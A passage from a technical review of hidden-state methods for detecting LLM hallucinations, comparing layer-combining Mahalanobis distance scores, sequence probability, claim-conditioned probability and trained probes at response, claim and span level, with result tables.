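This probably doesn't explain the findings of Vazhentsev and colleagues. Their pooled scores had just as many chances to peak in the middle by luck, but they usually did best at the last layer. It could still exaggerate ATMD's middle-layer advantage on a particular dataset.

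*Grounding Probes* measures a similar bias directly. The researchers chose the best of 84 combinations of model and blending weight on one random half of their test data and scored it on the other half. Over 400 repetitions, the winning score overstated performance on new data by only 0.002 AUROC. Their test set has 2,700 responses, so chance has little effect on the scores. With a few hundred responses, the overstatement could be much larger. They chose the layer by cross-validation on training data, which avoids this bias. Hussain and Kantarcioglu avoided it more simply, by fixing their four depths before seeing any results.

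### How deep is the middle?

"Middle layer" has no standard meaning. Layer 16 is halfway up Llama 3.1 8B, but only 38% of the way up the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B and 20% of the way up the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. For several trained probes, the table gives the layers used as a share of the model's depth.

| Source | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* | Mistral 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
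| *Grounding Probes* | Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| *Grounding Probes* | Qwen2.5 3B | 22 of 36 | 61% |
| *Grounding Probes* | Qwen2.5 7B | 17 of 28 | 61% |
| *Grounding Probes* | Qwen2.5 14B | 29 of 48 | 60% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama 3.3 70B | 48, 56, 64 and 68 of 80 | 60–85% |

These depths agree better than the layer numbers do, so a user moving a detector to a new model should keep the same proportional depth rather than the same layer number. A search between 50% and 85% of the model's depth would cover all of them, but it should also include the last layer, because ATMD sometimes peaks there. The user should repeat the search for each new task as well as each new model, because Wang and colleagues found that the best layer varied between datasets even for the same model.

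## Does combining the scores of all layers remove the need to choose one?

Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by training a regression to weight the scores from all layers. When the regression is trained on graded responses from the target task, it usually does at least as well as the best single layer. Without such responses, the learned weights are much less reliable, and most of the useful signal comes from sequence probability.

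### From 32 scores to one

They call the method SATMD when it uses Mahalanobis distance (MD) and SATRMD when it uses the relative version (RMD), with the S standing for "supervised". It has five steps:

1. Split the graded training responses into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit the densities at every layer to the good responses, as for ATMD and ATRMD.
3. For each response in the second part, compute the average token distance at every layer. This gives 32 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B and 42 for Gemma 2 9B.
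4. Compress these numbers to ten with principal component analysis (PCA), then fit a linear regression that predicts the response's quality, with the sign reversed so that a high score means doubtful.
5. Refit the means and covariances on both parts together, and keep the regression.

The compression and the regression are both linear, so the final score is a weighted sum of the layers' distances. If errors look more typical than correct answers at some layer, the regression can give that layer a negative weight, whereas a user who only picks a layer can't reverse its score.

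The split matters because a covariance matrix fits the tokens used to estimate it better than new ones. With 10,000 independent tokens in 4,096 dimensions, those tokens have an average MD of 4,096, while new tokens from the same distribution average about 6,900. Because the fit uses only good responses, scoring those same responses would make good ones look closer than bad ones even if the hidden states contained no information about errors.

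If step 5 doubles the reference data to 20,000 tokens, the average distance for new tokens falls to about 5,200, but the regression weights are still fitted to the old scale. If every layer's distances shrink by the same factor and the regression uses only those distances, the ranking stays the same. If the regression includes other features, the balance between them and the distances changes.

The method compresses the layer scores with PCA because neighbouring layers give similar scores. Suppose two layers' scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. PCA replaces them with a shared component, with variance 1.98, and a difference component, with variance 0.02. A regression would estimate the weight of the difference component about ten times less precisely, so dropping it removes a lot of noise. The risk is that PCA keeps the components that vary most, whether or not they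 track errors. In practice, the number of components matters little. Ten or 20 worked best on most datasets, two were slightly better on CNN/DailyMail and TruthfulQA, and results were stable above five.

### Two ways to add sequence probability

The simplest way to include sequence probability (MSP), the model's probability for the response, is to add it to the regression as an eleventh feature. This version is called SATRMD+MSP.

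The other way is hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), a method that compares ranks instead of raw scores. Let $U_1$ be the MSP uncertainty and $U_2$ the SATRMD score. HUQ ranks each new response against the second part of the training data, using one of three rules:

- If $U_2$ is below a threshold, the response counts as familiar, and HUQ uses only its $U_1$ rank among the familiar training responses.
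- If the response is familiar but $U_1$ is above a second threshold, HUQ uses its $U_1$ rank among all of the training responses.
- If the response is unfamiliar, HUQ mixes both ranks, $(1-\alpha)R(U_2)+\alpha R(U_1)$, where $R$ is the rank among all of the training responses.

Suppose the second part has 1,000 responses, of which 600 are familiar. A familiar response with typical sequence probability gets a rank of about 300. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, an unfamiliar response that ranks 900th by SATRMD and 400th by MSP gets 0.7 × 900 + 0.3 × 400 = 750. HUQ tunes the two thresholds and $\alpha$ on the second part, so it replaces the choice of layer with three settings that also need labels.

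### What each part contributes

The table gives PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, with quality measured by accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU and by AlignScore elsewhere.

| Dataset | MSP | SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | HUQ-SATRMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| SamSum | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.297 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.211 |
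| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.450 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.653 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |

SATRMD alone beats sequence probability (MSP) on only six of the 11 datasets, so combining layers doesn't make the distances a reliable replacement for this low-compute baseline. The benefit of adding the distances to MSP depends heavily on the task. They raise PRR by just 0.015 on TriviaQA, but account for most of the combined score's performance on GSM8k. On MMLU, the combination scores far above either part, so the two must detect different errors. With Gemma, however, MSP alone reaches 0.784 on MMLU, and SATRMD+MSP does slightly worse, at 0.769.

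The two ways of adding probability also fail in different cases. On PubMedQA with Gemma, MSP ranks responses backwards, with a PRR of −0.526 under ROUGE-L. The regression can correct for this by giving MSP a negative weight, and SATMD+MSP scores 0.581. HUQ always treats a low probability as a sign of an unreliable response within the familiar group, and HUQ-SATMD scores −0.527. The regression does worse on SciQ with Llama, where SATMD+MSP scores 0.178, although SATMD scores 0.385 and MSP 0.582. On MMLU with Gemma, it scores 0.320, although its parts score 0.657 and 0.784. Vazhentsev and colleagues don't discuss these cases. The regression possibly fails because it minimises squared error instead of optimising the ranking, so a few extreme values can distort it. HUQ uses ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, and it avoids both of the regression's failures.

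Vazhentsev and colleagues report that SATMD and SATRMD often match or beat the best single layer. This comparison is demanding because the best single layer is chosen by its results on the test data. But the regression is also trained on graded responses, which a single-layer distance uses only to select its reference tokens. A fairer comparison would use the second part of the training data to choose the single layer, but they don't report that result.

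SAPLMA, the trained probe used for comparison, reads one middle layer here. SATRMD without sequence probability beats it in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and quality measure with Llama, but in only 7 of 16 with Gemma. Across these combinations, SATRMD+MSP has the best average rank among 14 methods for both models, at 2.94 with Llama and 3.31 with Gemma. HUQ-SATRMD is second at 3.44 and 3.62, and SAPLMA is third at 5.50 and 5.19. Part of SATRMD+MSP's lead over SAPLMA comes from sequence probability, which the probe doesn't receive.

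RMD's advantage over MD is uneven for the distances alone and stays uneven when sequence probability is added. The next table shows how often the RMD version has the higher PRR, and the mean rank among the six versions, where a lower rank is better.

| Version | Llama: RMD higher | Llama: rank, MD / RMD | Gemma: RMD higher | Gemma: rank, MD / RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances only | 12 of 16 | 4.75 / 3.69 | 8 of 16 | 4.25 / 3.94 |
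| Hybrid (HUQ) | 13 of 16, one tie | 4.56 / 2.94 | 9 of 16, one tie | 3.75 / 3.06 |
| Probability as a feature | 8 of 16 | 2.50 / 2.56 | 10 of 16 | 3.44 / 2.56 |

With Llama, SATMD+MSP has a slightly better mean rank than SATRMD+MSP. But SATRMD+MSP scores at most 0.058 lower on any dataset, and it scores 0.364 higher on SciQ.

### When the task changes

The layer weights a regression learns on one task can be wrong for another. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this with Llama by leaving out one dataset at a time, training on 400 examples from each of the others, and testing on the one left out. They used AlignScore as the target throughout. The table compares these results with those from training and testing on the same task.

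| Test dataset (quality measure) | MSP | SATRMD+MSP: same task | SATRMD+MSP: other tasks | HUQ-SATRMD: same task | HUQ-SATRMD: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (ROUGE-L) | 0.452 | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.486 | 0.413 |
| SamSum (AlignScore) | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | 0.297 | 0.466 | 0.304 | 0.386 | 0.293 |
| MedQUAD (AlignScore) | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.506 | 0.355 |
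| TruthfulQA (AlignScore) | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.308 | 0.283 |
| SciQ (AlignScore) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.653 | 0.644 |
| MMLU (accuracy) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 0.770 |

HUQ-SATRMD has the best mean rank of the eight methods tested, at 1.71, followed by MSP at 2.29 and SATRMD+MSP at 3.00. SAPLMA does much worse, with PRRs between −0.097 and 0.241.

HUQ's success here is weak evidence about the layer weights. Its PRR is within 0.011 of MSP's in four of the seven rows, and without MMLU, HUQ averages 0.370 and MSP 0.364. HUQ transfers well mainly because it stays close to sequence probability, which needs no training. MMLU is an exception, and surprisingly, HUQ does better there after training on other tasks than after training on MMLU itself.

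SATRMD+MSP depends more on what the regression has learned, and it falls below MSP in three of the seven rows. The layer weights may not be the only cause, because the reference tokens also come from other tasks. The test never changes just one of the two, so it can't separate their effects. Weights learned on a single task would probably transfer worse than these, because training on several tasks favours weights that work for more than one of them.

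Adapting to a new task may not require many labels. With 200 to 500 training examples from the same task, the combined methods did only slightly worse than with 2,000 to 5,000 on every dataset except SamSum and MedQUAD. A few hundred graded responses from the new task are therefore likely to help more than thousands from old tasks.

Another option is to combine layers without training. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) does this with RAUQ, a score that combines token probabilities with the attention each token pays to the one before it. RAUQ is computed at each layer in the middle third of the model, and the maximum is taken as the final score. Taking the median instead changed the average PRR by 0.001, and using labels to choose the best single layer brought only minor improvements. RAUQ isn't a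 density score, so these results may not hold for distances, but a plain average of ATRMD over the middle layers would be easy to test. Comparing it with SATRMD would show how much of SATRMD's performance comes from learned weights and how much from using several layers.

### Time and memory

Reading every layer adds little time. In the 2025 experiments, HUQ-SATRMD added 5.3% to Llama's running time and SATRMD+MSP added 7.6%. Methods that generate several responses and compare them added 315% to 700%. SAPLMA, which reads one layer and stores no covariance matrix, added 0.04%.

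Memory is a bigger problem. A covariance matrix for hidden states of 4,096 numbers takes about 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision, so 32 layers need about 2.1 gigabytes. RMD doubles this to 4.3 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of the 16 gigabytes an 8-billion-parameter model needs in 16-bit precision. RMD on a single layer needs only 134 megabytes, which is a good reason to choose one layer if memory is tight. Because the matrices are symmetric, storing only half of each would halve the memory they need.

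### Learning from the spread between layers

SATMD averages over tokens before it combines layers, so it loses the order of the tokens and any sign that several layers react to the same word. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the layers first and keeps every token. Its method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), is a trained classifier that uses no reference distribution and measures how much a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer.

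For each token, SIVR computes three numbers. The first is generalised variance, $\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of that one token's hidden states across the layers and $\alpha$ is a small constant. It measures the volume over which they spread. The second is circular variance,

$$c_t = 1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\hat h_t^{\,l}\right\rVert,$$

where $\hat h_t^{\,l}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ scaled to length 1, and layer 0 is the input vector. It measures changes of direction. With two layers, it is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.29 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. The third number is token entropy, which comes from the output probabilities. A small transformer reads these numbers for the whole response, together with ten principal components of the hidden states, and estimates the probability that the response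 is wrong.

Srey and colleagues compared SIVR with SATMD+MSP on 12 datasets of questions and true-or-false statements. The table gives average AUROC in percent. TAD is another trained detector, based on attention weights and token probabilities. The "hidden states only" column gives the AUROC of SIVR's classifier without the three variance features.

| Model | MSP | SATMD+MSP | SAPLMA | TAD | Hidden states only | SIVR |
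|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0 | 71.2 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 65.1 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 75.5 | 78.1 |

SIVR beat SATMD+MSP in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the five exceptions involved maths problems, which the distances of Vazhentsev and colleagues also worked well on. In an appendix, Srey and colleagues report similar leads of 5.0 and 7.5 points on two Qwen3 models.

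Variance between layers accounts for only part of this lead. The classifier that uses only hidden states closes between half and four-fifths of the gap between SATMD+MSP and SIVR. Token entropy also contributes. With Ministral, adding it to the two variance measures raises the result from 71.3 to 76.3.

The comparison also puts the density method at a disadvantage. Srey and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset, or 800 questions for TriviaQA, compared with 5,000 in the original SATMD experiments. They prompted for only the final answer, so the responses should be short. If they split the data in half and kept only correct answers, as in the original method, they probably fitted the TriviaQA density on far fewer tokens than the 4,096 hidden-state dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested only SATMD+MSP, the less stable version in the Gemma results, and not SATRMD or distances without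 sequence probability.

Keeping every token doesn't solve short errors either. Srey and colleagues found that SIVR can miss a mistake confined to a single decisive token in an otherwise fluent response. It can also flag correct answers that contain rare names or technical terms, as one would expect a distance-based score to do.

Srey and colleagues tested transfer more severely than Vazhentsev and colleagues did, by training on one dataset and testing on another. With Ministral, the average AUROC of hidden-state features fell by 21.7 points to 49.4, no better than chance. The three variance features fell by 12.2 points to 60.6, and the full SIVR by 14.7 points to 58.7. Adding hidden-state components to the variance features therefore raised AUROC on familiar tasks but lowered it slightly on new ones. A compact summary of the layers seems to transfer better than the raw vectors, which is encouraging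 for SATMD, since SATMD also reduces each layer to one number. But the test did not include SATMD, and even the best features lost more than a third of their advantage over chance.

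## Can token scores pick out a false claim or a hallucinated span?

Token distances can pick out false claims only weakly. In the main test, they did about as well as the model's own probability for each claim and clearly worse than a probability score designed for fact-checking. They were more useful when added to that score. The evidence on hallucinated spans comes from other kinds of detector.

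### From tokens to claims

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) describe a way to score each claim that would work with almost any token score. They use a second language model to split the response into claims, match each claim to the words that express it, and combine the scores of those words into one. They highlight a claim if its score crosses a threshold chosen on validation data.

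Claims often share words, which makes a false claim harder to tell from a true one. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1870". The birthplace is right, but she was born in 1867. Each claim has six words, and both include "Marie Curie was born". Suppose correct words have an average distance of 50, the wrong year has an average of 80, and each word's score has a standard deviation of 10. The table shows each claim's expected score under three ways of combining the word scores. The AUROC is for separating the false claim from a true claim of the same length in another sentence, assuming all word scores are independent.

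| Claim score | True birthplace | False year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six words | 50 | 55 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two words that aren't shared | 50 | 65 | 0.93 |
| Largest of the six | 63 | 80 | 0.94 |

Averaging reduces a difference of 30 to 5, because the wrong word's score is averaged with those of five correct words. The four shared words don't affect a comparison between these two claims, because their scores are the same in both averages and cancel out. The false claim would outscore the other claim 93% of the time. Averaging becomes a problem when the detector ranks claims from many sentences, as it must to apply one threshold to all of them.

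Word order also matters. In the original sentence the year comes last, so no other word's hidden state can reflect it. In "In 1870 Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", every word of the true claim follows the error. If attention to the wrong year raised each later word's distance by 6, the true claim would average 56 and the false one 59, narrowing the gap to 3. The true claim would then score higher than the false claim did in the original order.

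When Fadeeva and colleagues display the results, they don't highlight words that belong to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one. In the Curie sentence, only "in 1870" would be highlighted. This makes the display clearer but doesn't change the claim scores.

The best way to combine word scores depends on the score. For entropy, Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the largest value in a claim worked noticeably better than the average or the smallest. They multiply probabilities instead. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) compared the mean, maximum, geometric mean and product for several scores based on output probabilities, and the product worked best for all of them.

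That result doesn't carry over directly to distances. Multiplying Gaussian densities amounts to adding squared distances, and each correct word adds roughly the number of dimensions to the total. In the Curie example, the false six-word claim would total 330, while an entirely correct seven-word claim would total 350. Anyone adding distances should first subtract from each one the value expected for a correct word. RMD already does part of this.

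### Claim-conditioned probability

The probability of a claim's words is a noisy guide to whether the claim is true, because a word can have low probability for reasons unrelated to the facts. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that the model could mention several things next, such as a person's birthplace or birth year, and could word each of them in several ways. They designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to remove both sources of uncertainty and keep only the uncertainty about the fact itself.

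CCP starts with the most probable candidates for each word. It substitutes each candidate into the text so far and uses a natural language inference model to compare the result with what the model actually wrote. This model judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If $E$ is the set of candidates that entail the original wording, including the chosen word, and $C$ is the set that contradict it, then

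$$\mathrm{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k\in E} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\in E\cup C} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})},$$

where $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th candidate for word $j$ and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. Neutral candidates drop out of both sums because they would start a different claim. Function words such as "in" always get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of its words' CCPs.

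In the Curie sentence, suppose the model gave "Warsaw" and "1870" a probability of 0.5 each. Ordinary probability would rate the two words as equally doubtful. The alternatives can be very different, though:

| Chosen word | Same meaning | Contradiction | Different claim | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw (0.5) | Warszawa (0.1) | Paris (0.1) | 1867 (0.3) | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 |
| 1870 (0.5) | none | 1867 (0.4) | the (0.1) | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 |

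If the other words have a CCP of 1, the uncertainty is 0.14 for the birthplace and 0.44 for the year. In a real example, a model wrote in a biography of Madonna that she had won 20 Grammy awards. CCP flagged that incorrect number, while ordinary probability flagged a correct claim.

CCP can't catch an error that the model makes with confidence. If the model gives the wrong year, "1870", a probability of 0.95, CCP will be close to 1. A hidden-state distance could still flag the claim if the hidden states for that year were unusual, so the two scores might catch different errors.

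### The claim test on Mistral 7B

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this combination in 2025 on claims written by Mistral 7B Instruct. They compared CCP, SATRMD (the regression on every layer's average token distances) and two combinations of them. SATRMD+CCP adds CCP to the regression as a feature. HUQ-SATRMD combines ranks, as in the previous section, and probably uses CCP in place of sequence probability. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether its own claim is true.

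| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Maximum claim probability | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| P(True) | 0.638 | 0.276 |
| SATRMD | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| SATRMD+CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| HUQ-SATRMD | 0.750 | 0.410 |

SATRMD is clearly better than chance but hardly better than the two simplest baselines. It beats maximum claim probability, the claim-level version of MSP, by 0.027 AUROC and 0.004 PR-AUC, and its PR-AUC is slightly below that of P(True). These are poor results for a method that needs labelled claims and a covariance matrix for every layer. CCP does much better without training on claim labels.

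Vazhentsev and colleagues don't name the dataset or say how many claims it contains. They take the task from Fadeeva and colleagues, so the claims probably come from biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled theirs with FActScore, an automatic system that checks claims against an outside source, and confirmed through human evaluation that the labels were adequate. Probably about one in six claims in the Mistral test were false, since SAPLMA performed at chance and had a PR-AUC of 0.166.

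Small differences are hard to judge without the number of claims. With 1,000 claims, one in six false, each AUROC near 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.025, so SATRMD's lead over maximum claim probability could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty would be larger because claims from the same response share words and context.

The gains from combining the scores are more convincing than SATRMD's own result. A linear regression on CCP alone can't improve its AUROC unless CCP ranks claims backwards, because rescaling a score doesn't change the order of the claims. Apart from sampling error, the rise from 0.716 to 0.739 must therefore come from the distances, so density adds some claim-level information that CCP misses.

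That information may reflect the kind of token or claim rather than the error. Distances vary with the kind of token, and some kinds of claim are more often false than others. If digits sit far from the reference mean, and biographies get dates wrong more often than occupations, a regression can improve its ranking by giving higher scores to all claims that contain numbers. This would be useful in practice, but the detector could not tell whether 1870 or 1867 was the correct year. A comparison restricted to claims about dates would show how much of the gain remains.

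Vazhentsev and colleagues also don't explain how they adapted SATRMD to claims. The obvious version averages the distances over each claim's tokens at every layer. Claim labels could also give a cleaner reference set, which could include only the tokens of true claims from a response that also contains false ones. But true and false claims can share tokens. In the Curie sentence, "Marie Curie was born" belongs to both a true claim and a false one.

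A probe can find a useful signal in the hidden states of a claim's tokens, so SAPLMA's near-random result in the earlier test probably reflects how that probe was set up or trained. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, also applied SAPLMA to claims in biographies, using the next version of the same Mistral model. They trained it to score individual tokens and averaged the scores over each claim, which gave a PR-AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for a random score. With the same training on biographies, SAPLMA also beat CCP on claims about cities, books, artworks, landmarks and events, tied with it on films and lost on inventions.

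### A second test, with claims read on their own

Only one of three later studies of claim-level detection reruns SATRMD. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on nine datasets with three models. SATRMD again did about as well as the simplest baseline, sequence probability, with an average AUROC of 66.6% compared with 68.8%.

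Unlike in the Mistral test, the model reads each claim as a separate text, whoever wrote it, so the hidden states don't come from the original response. Every token belongs to the claim, so there is no need to match claims to tokens. But each claim has to make sense on its own, so the researchers filtered out vague ones such as "He rose to international fame". This removed 55% of the claims in one dataset and left 52,668 in total.

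The training data also differ. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues trained SATRMD and most of the other supervised methods only on claims derived from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, so the results on the other eight datasets show how well these methods transfer. The table gives AUROC in percent for five datasets, with SATRMD listed first and sequence probability second.

| Source of claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4 mini |
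|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, same kind as in training | 81.3 / 78.2 | 78.7 / 75.3 | 73.8 / 71.5 |
| Common Claims, general statements by GPT-3 | 69.9 / 65.0 | 69.0 / 63.9 | 69.0 / 63.8 |
| CounterFact, true facts and altered versions | 60.6 / 70.1 | 58.0 / 64.7 | 59.0 / 61.6 |
| UHead, long answers on well-known subjects | 62.9 / 69.9 | 54.2 / 68.8 | 58.6 / 66.2 |
| WildHallucinations, long answers on obscure subjects | 64.3 / 70.0 | 60.8 / 72.2 | 58.6 / 67.4 |

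SATRMD outperformed sequence probability on PopQA with all three models, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. Across all nine datasets and three models, it did better in 13 of 27 comparisons. Its largest losses were on claims taken from long answers, where a claim detector would be most useful. It trailed in all six of those comparisons, by 5.7 to 14.6 points.

The false claims in CounterFact are true statements with one item replaced, such as a person's citizenship. Because the replacement is still a country, its hidden state may look ordinary even when the model gives the word a low probability. That would explain why SATRMD does badly on CounterFact. It also trails sequence probability on a similar set of statements that place cities in the right or wrong country. But it does better than sequence probability on template statements about companies, so a swapped word can't be the whole explanation.

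CCP also did much worse in this test, with an average AUROC of 61.9%, partly because it fell to 48.6% with Phi-4 mini. It was also slow, taking about 563 milliseconds per claim with Ministral, compared with 31 for SATRMD and 30 for sequence probability. The earlier test suggests that the distances work best when added to a probability score, which would take little extra computing time, but this study didn't test any such combination.

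INTRA, which the same researchers proposed, had the highest average, at 73.3%. Like SATRMD, it uses a regression to combine one score from each layer, but its scores come from trained linear classifiers rather than distances. INTRA also learns how much weight to give each token and uses only the middle third of the layers. With Llama it averaged 77.7%, compared with 69.6% for SATRMD.

Restricting the layers explains little of that gap. When INTRA used all of Llama's layers it still averaged 76.3%, so about 6.7 of the 8.1 points come from its other differences, mainly the classifiers and the learned token weights. The choice of layers did matter in more extreme cases:

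| Layers used by INTRA | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | 65.3 |
| 24–32 | 68.0 |
| 16 only | 74.4 |
| 13–19 | 77.9 |
| 8–24 | 77.3 |
| All | 76.3 |

A trained detector also works best on claims when it uses several middle layers. A density score might do better if it were limited to those layers too. SATRMD uses every layer here, and a regression trained on one kind of claim could easily put weight on a layer that doesn't help with another kind.

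### Letting a detector see which claim it is judging

The other two studies don't include SATRMD. Shelmanov and colleagues compare CCP and simpler probability scores with trained detectors, and Dentan and colleagues compare only scores computed from output probabilities. Shelmanov and colleagues' trained detector is still relevant because it offers a way around the problem of shared words.

In a distance-based score, the words "Marie Curie was born" contribute the same numbers to the claim about her birthplace, "Warsaw", and the claim about her birth year, "1870". Shelmanov and colleagues' detector, UHead, marks whether each token belongs to the claim under test. A small transformer then processes the whole response, and the detector averages the transformer's outputs over the claim's tokens. The shared words can therefore contribute different values to the two claims.

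UHead reached a PR-AUC of 0.66 on the Mistral biographies, against 0.54 for SAPLMA. The two differ in design, and UHead uses attention weights and token probabilities instead of hidden states. When Shelmanov and colleagues gave UHead's architecture only hidden states, its PR-AUC on validation data was 0.582, against 0.642 with the standard features. Adding hidden states to the standard features lowered the score to 0.589. The versions with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, probably because the vectors contain so much information about the subject of the text.

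Adding distances to UHead's inputs should cause less overfitting than adding hidden states, because distances are much more compact. It would be a simple test of whether distances add information beyond attention and probability. The detector could also learn which tokens matter to each claim, which a plain average can't do.

Training data for such a detector are not hard to produce. Shelmanov and colleagues used GPT-4o to split 3,300 biographies into claims and label them for about $100. Their 800 test responses contained 18,852 claims, or about 24 each, so a few hundred responses can supply thousands of labels. Those labels will include any mistakes that GPT-4o makes.

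### From claims to spans

Span datasets avoid the matching step because their labels are attached to the response text. An annotator marks the first and last character of each hallucinated passage, and every token that overlaps the passage counts as hallucinated. RAGTruth and the multilingual dataset PsiloQA both have labels of this kind. RAGTruth's labels depend on what the supplied document supports, so a true statement can still count as a hallucination.

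Labels at this scale mark the wrong text exactly, but they locate the model's error less precisely. If an annotator marks "1870" and the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, all four digits count as hallucinated, even though the correct year, 1867, also begins with "18". A detector that reacts only at the "7" would correctly locate where the answer diverged from the truth, yet the evaluation would count the other three digits as misses. Tokens after the span can also carry a trace of the error but have a normal label, so a detector that reacts to them would be scored as producing false positives.

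The choice between reading a token's own hidden state and reading the one before it also matters more when locating an error within a response. Shifting every token score by one position barely changes the result for a whole response, but it can move the signal for a one-token error outside the span.

False alarms are another difficulty, because most tokens in a response are usually fine. Suppose hallucinated tokens score one standard deviation higher than normal ones. The AUROC would be 0.76, about the same as the best claim result on Mistral. In a response with 4 hallucinated tokens and 96 normal ones, a threshold two standard deviations above the normal average would flag, on average, 0.6 hallucinated tokens and 2.2 normal ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged tokens would be real errors.

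Dentan and colleagues focus on this precision problem. They split responses into short segments, which they call claims, though these are closer to spans because each is an unbroken piece of text. Their main test uses 9,359 human-labelled segments from 698 responses in four languages. Their score, Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), rises when the model's top candidates for the next token contradict one another. Two candidates count as contradictory if the same words tend to appear next to both in Wikipedia, as with "699" and "499" in a price.

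KTC's precision averaged 78% over the most suspicious segments, up to the point where it had found 20% of the errors, compared with 69% for CCP. CCP had the higher AUROC overall. In one response with nine segments, KTC flagged only the one error, a wrong price, while CCP also flagged several correct segments. KTC added 5.6% to the generation time without using a GPU. To justify its reference data and stored matrices, a per-token distance would have to compete with these results or improve them when combined with these methods.

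A response-level detector is at a disadvantage on this task because it must give every span in a response the same score. If every response contained one correct span and one hallucinated span, its AUROC would be 0.5, however well it judged whole responses. It can do better on real data because some responses contain more errors than others. *SpanUQ* (2026) reports that HaloScope, a trained detector that scores whole responses, trailed a model trained on spans by 11.1 AUROC points on average. Part of that gap may come from the span model's training rather than its finer scale.

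Training on spans also depends on realistic errors. According to Shelmanov and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues trained span-level probes in 2024 on hand-labelled responses and got worse results from synthetic hallucinations. A density fit could have the same problem. If someone edits a false year into a correct sentence, the model processes a word it might never have generated, and its hidden state may be unusual for that reason alone. A distance score could therefore perform much better on edited text than on the model's own mistakes.

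To test directly whether distances can pick out hallucinated spans, a researcher could use the RAGTruth responses of a single open model, such as Llama 2 13B. They would run the model again on each prompt and response to recover the hidden states, then fit one mean and covariance per layer to tokens outside the marked spans. All responses to the same document would stay in the same data split, and the researcher would choose the layer on validation responses. They would compute an MD and an RMD for each test token, both at its own position and at the one before. A moving average over three to five tokens would show whether neighbouring scores help.

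The comparison would need at least three baselines: the probability of each token, a linear probe on the same hidden states, and a score that gives every token its response's average distance. The researcher should calculate AUROC over all tokens together and also within each response that contains a hallucinated span, because a detector can do well on the pooled figure just by recognising bad responses, without locating the span. Comparing hallucinated numbers with correct numbers, and hallucinated names with correct names, would show whether the distance responds to the error or only to the kind of word.

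## What do these comparisons show about where error signals sit?

Comparisons between positions and layers show where a particular detector works, which is a narrower finding than where a model's errors leave a trace. Three different claims are involved: the hidden state at some token and layer may contain information about an error, a given detector may be able to detect that information there, and the model may use it, for example by hedging or refusing to answer. A density comparison directly tests only whether a Mahalanobis distance (MD) can detect the information. If the distance predicts errors, the hidden states must contain something correlated with them, but they may still contain plenty of such information when the distance fails to predict errors.

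### Present but not readable

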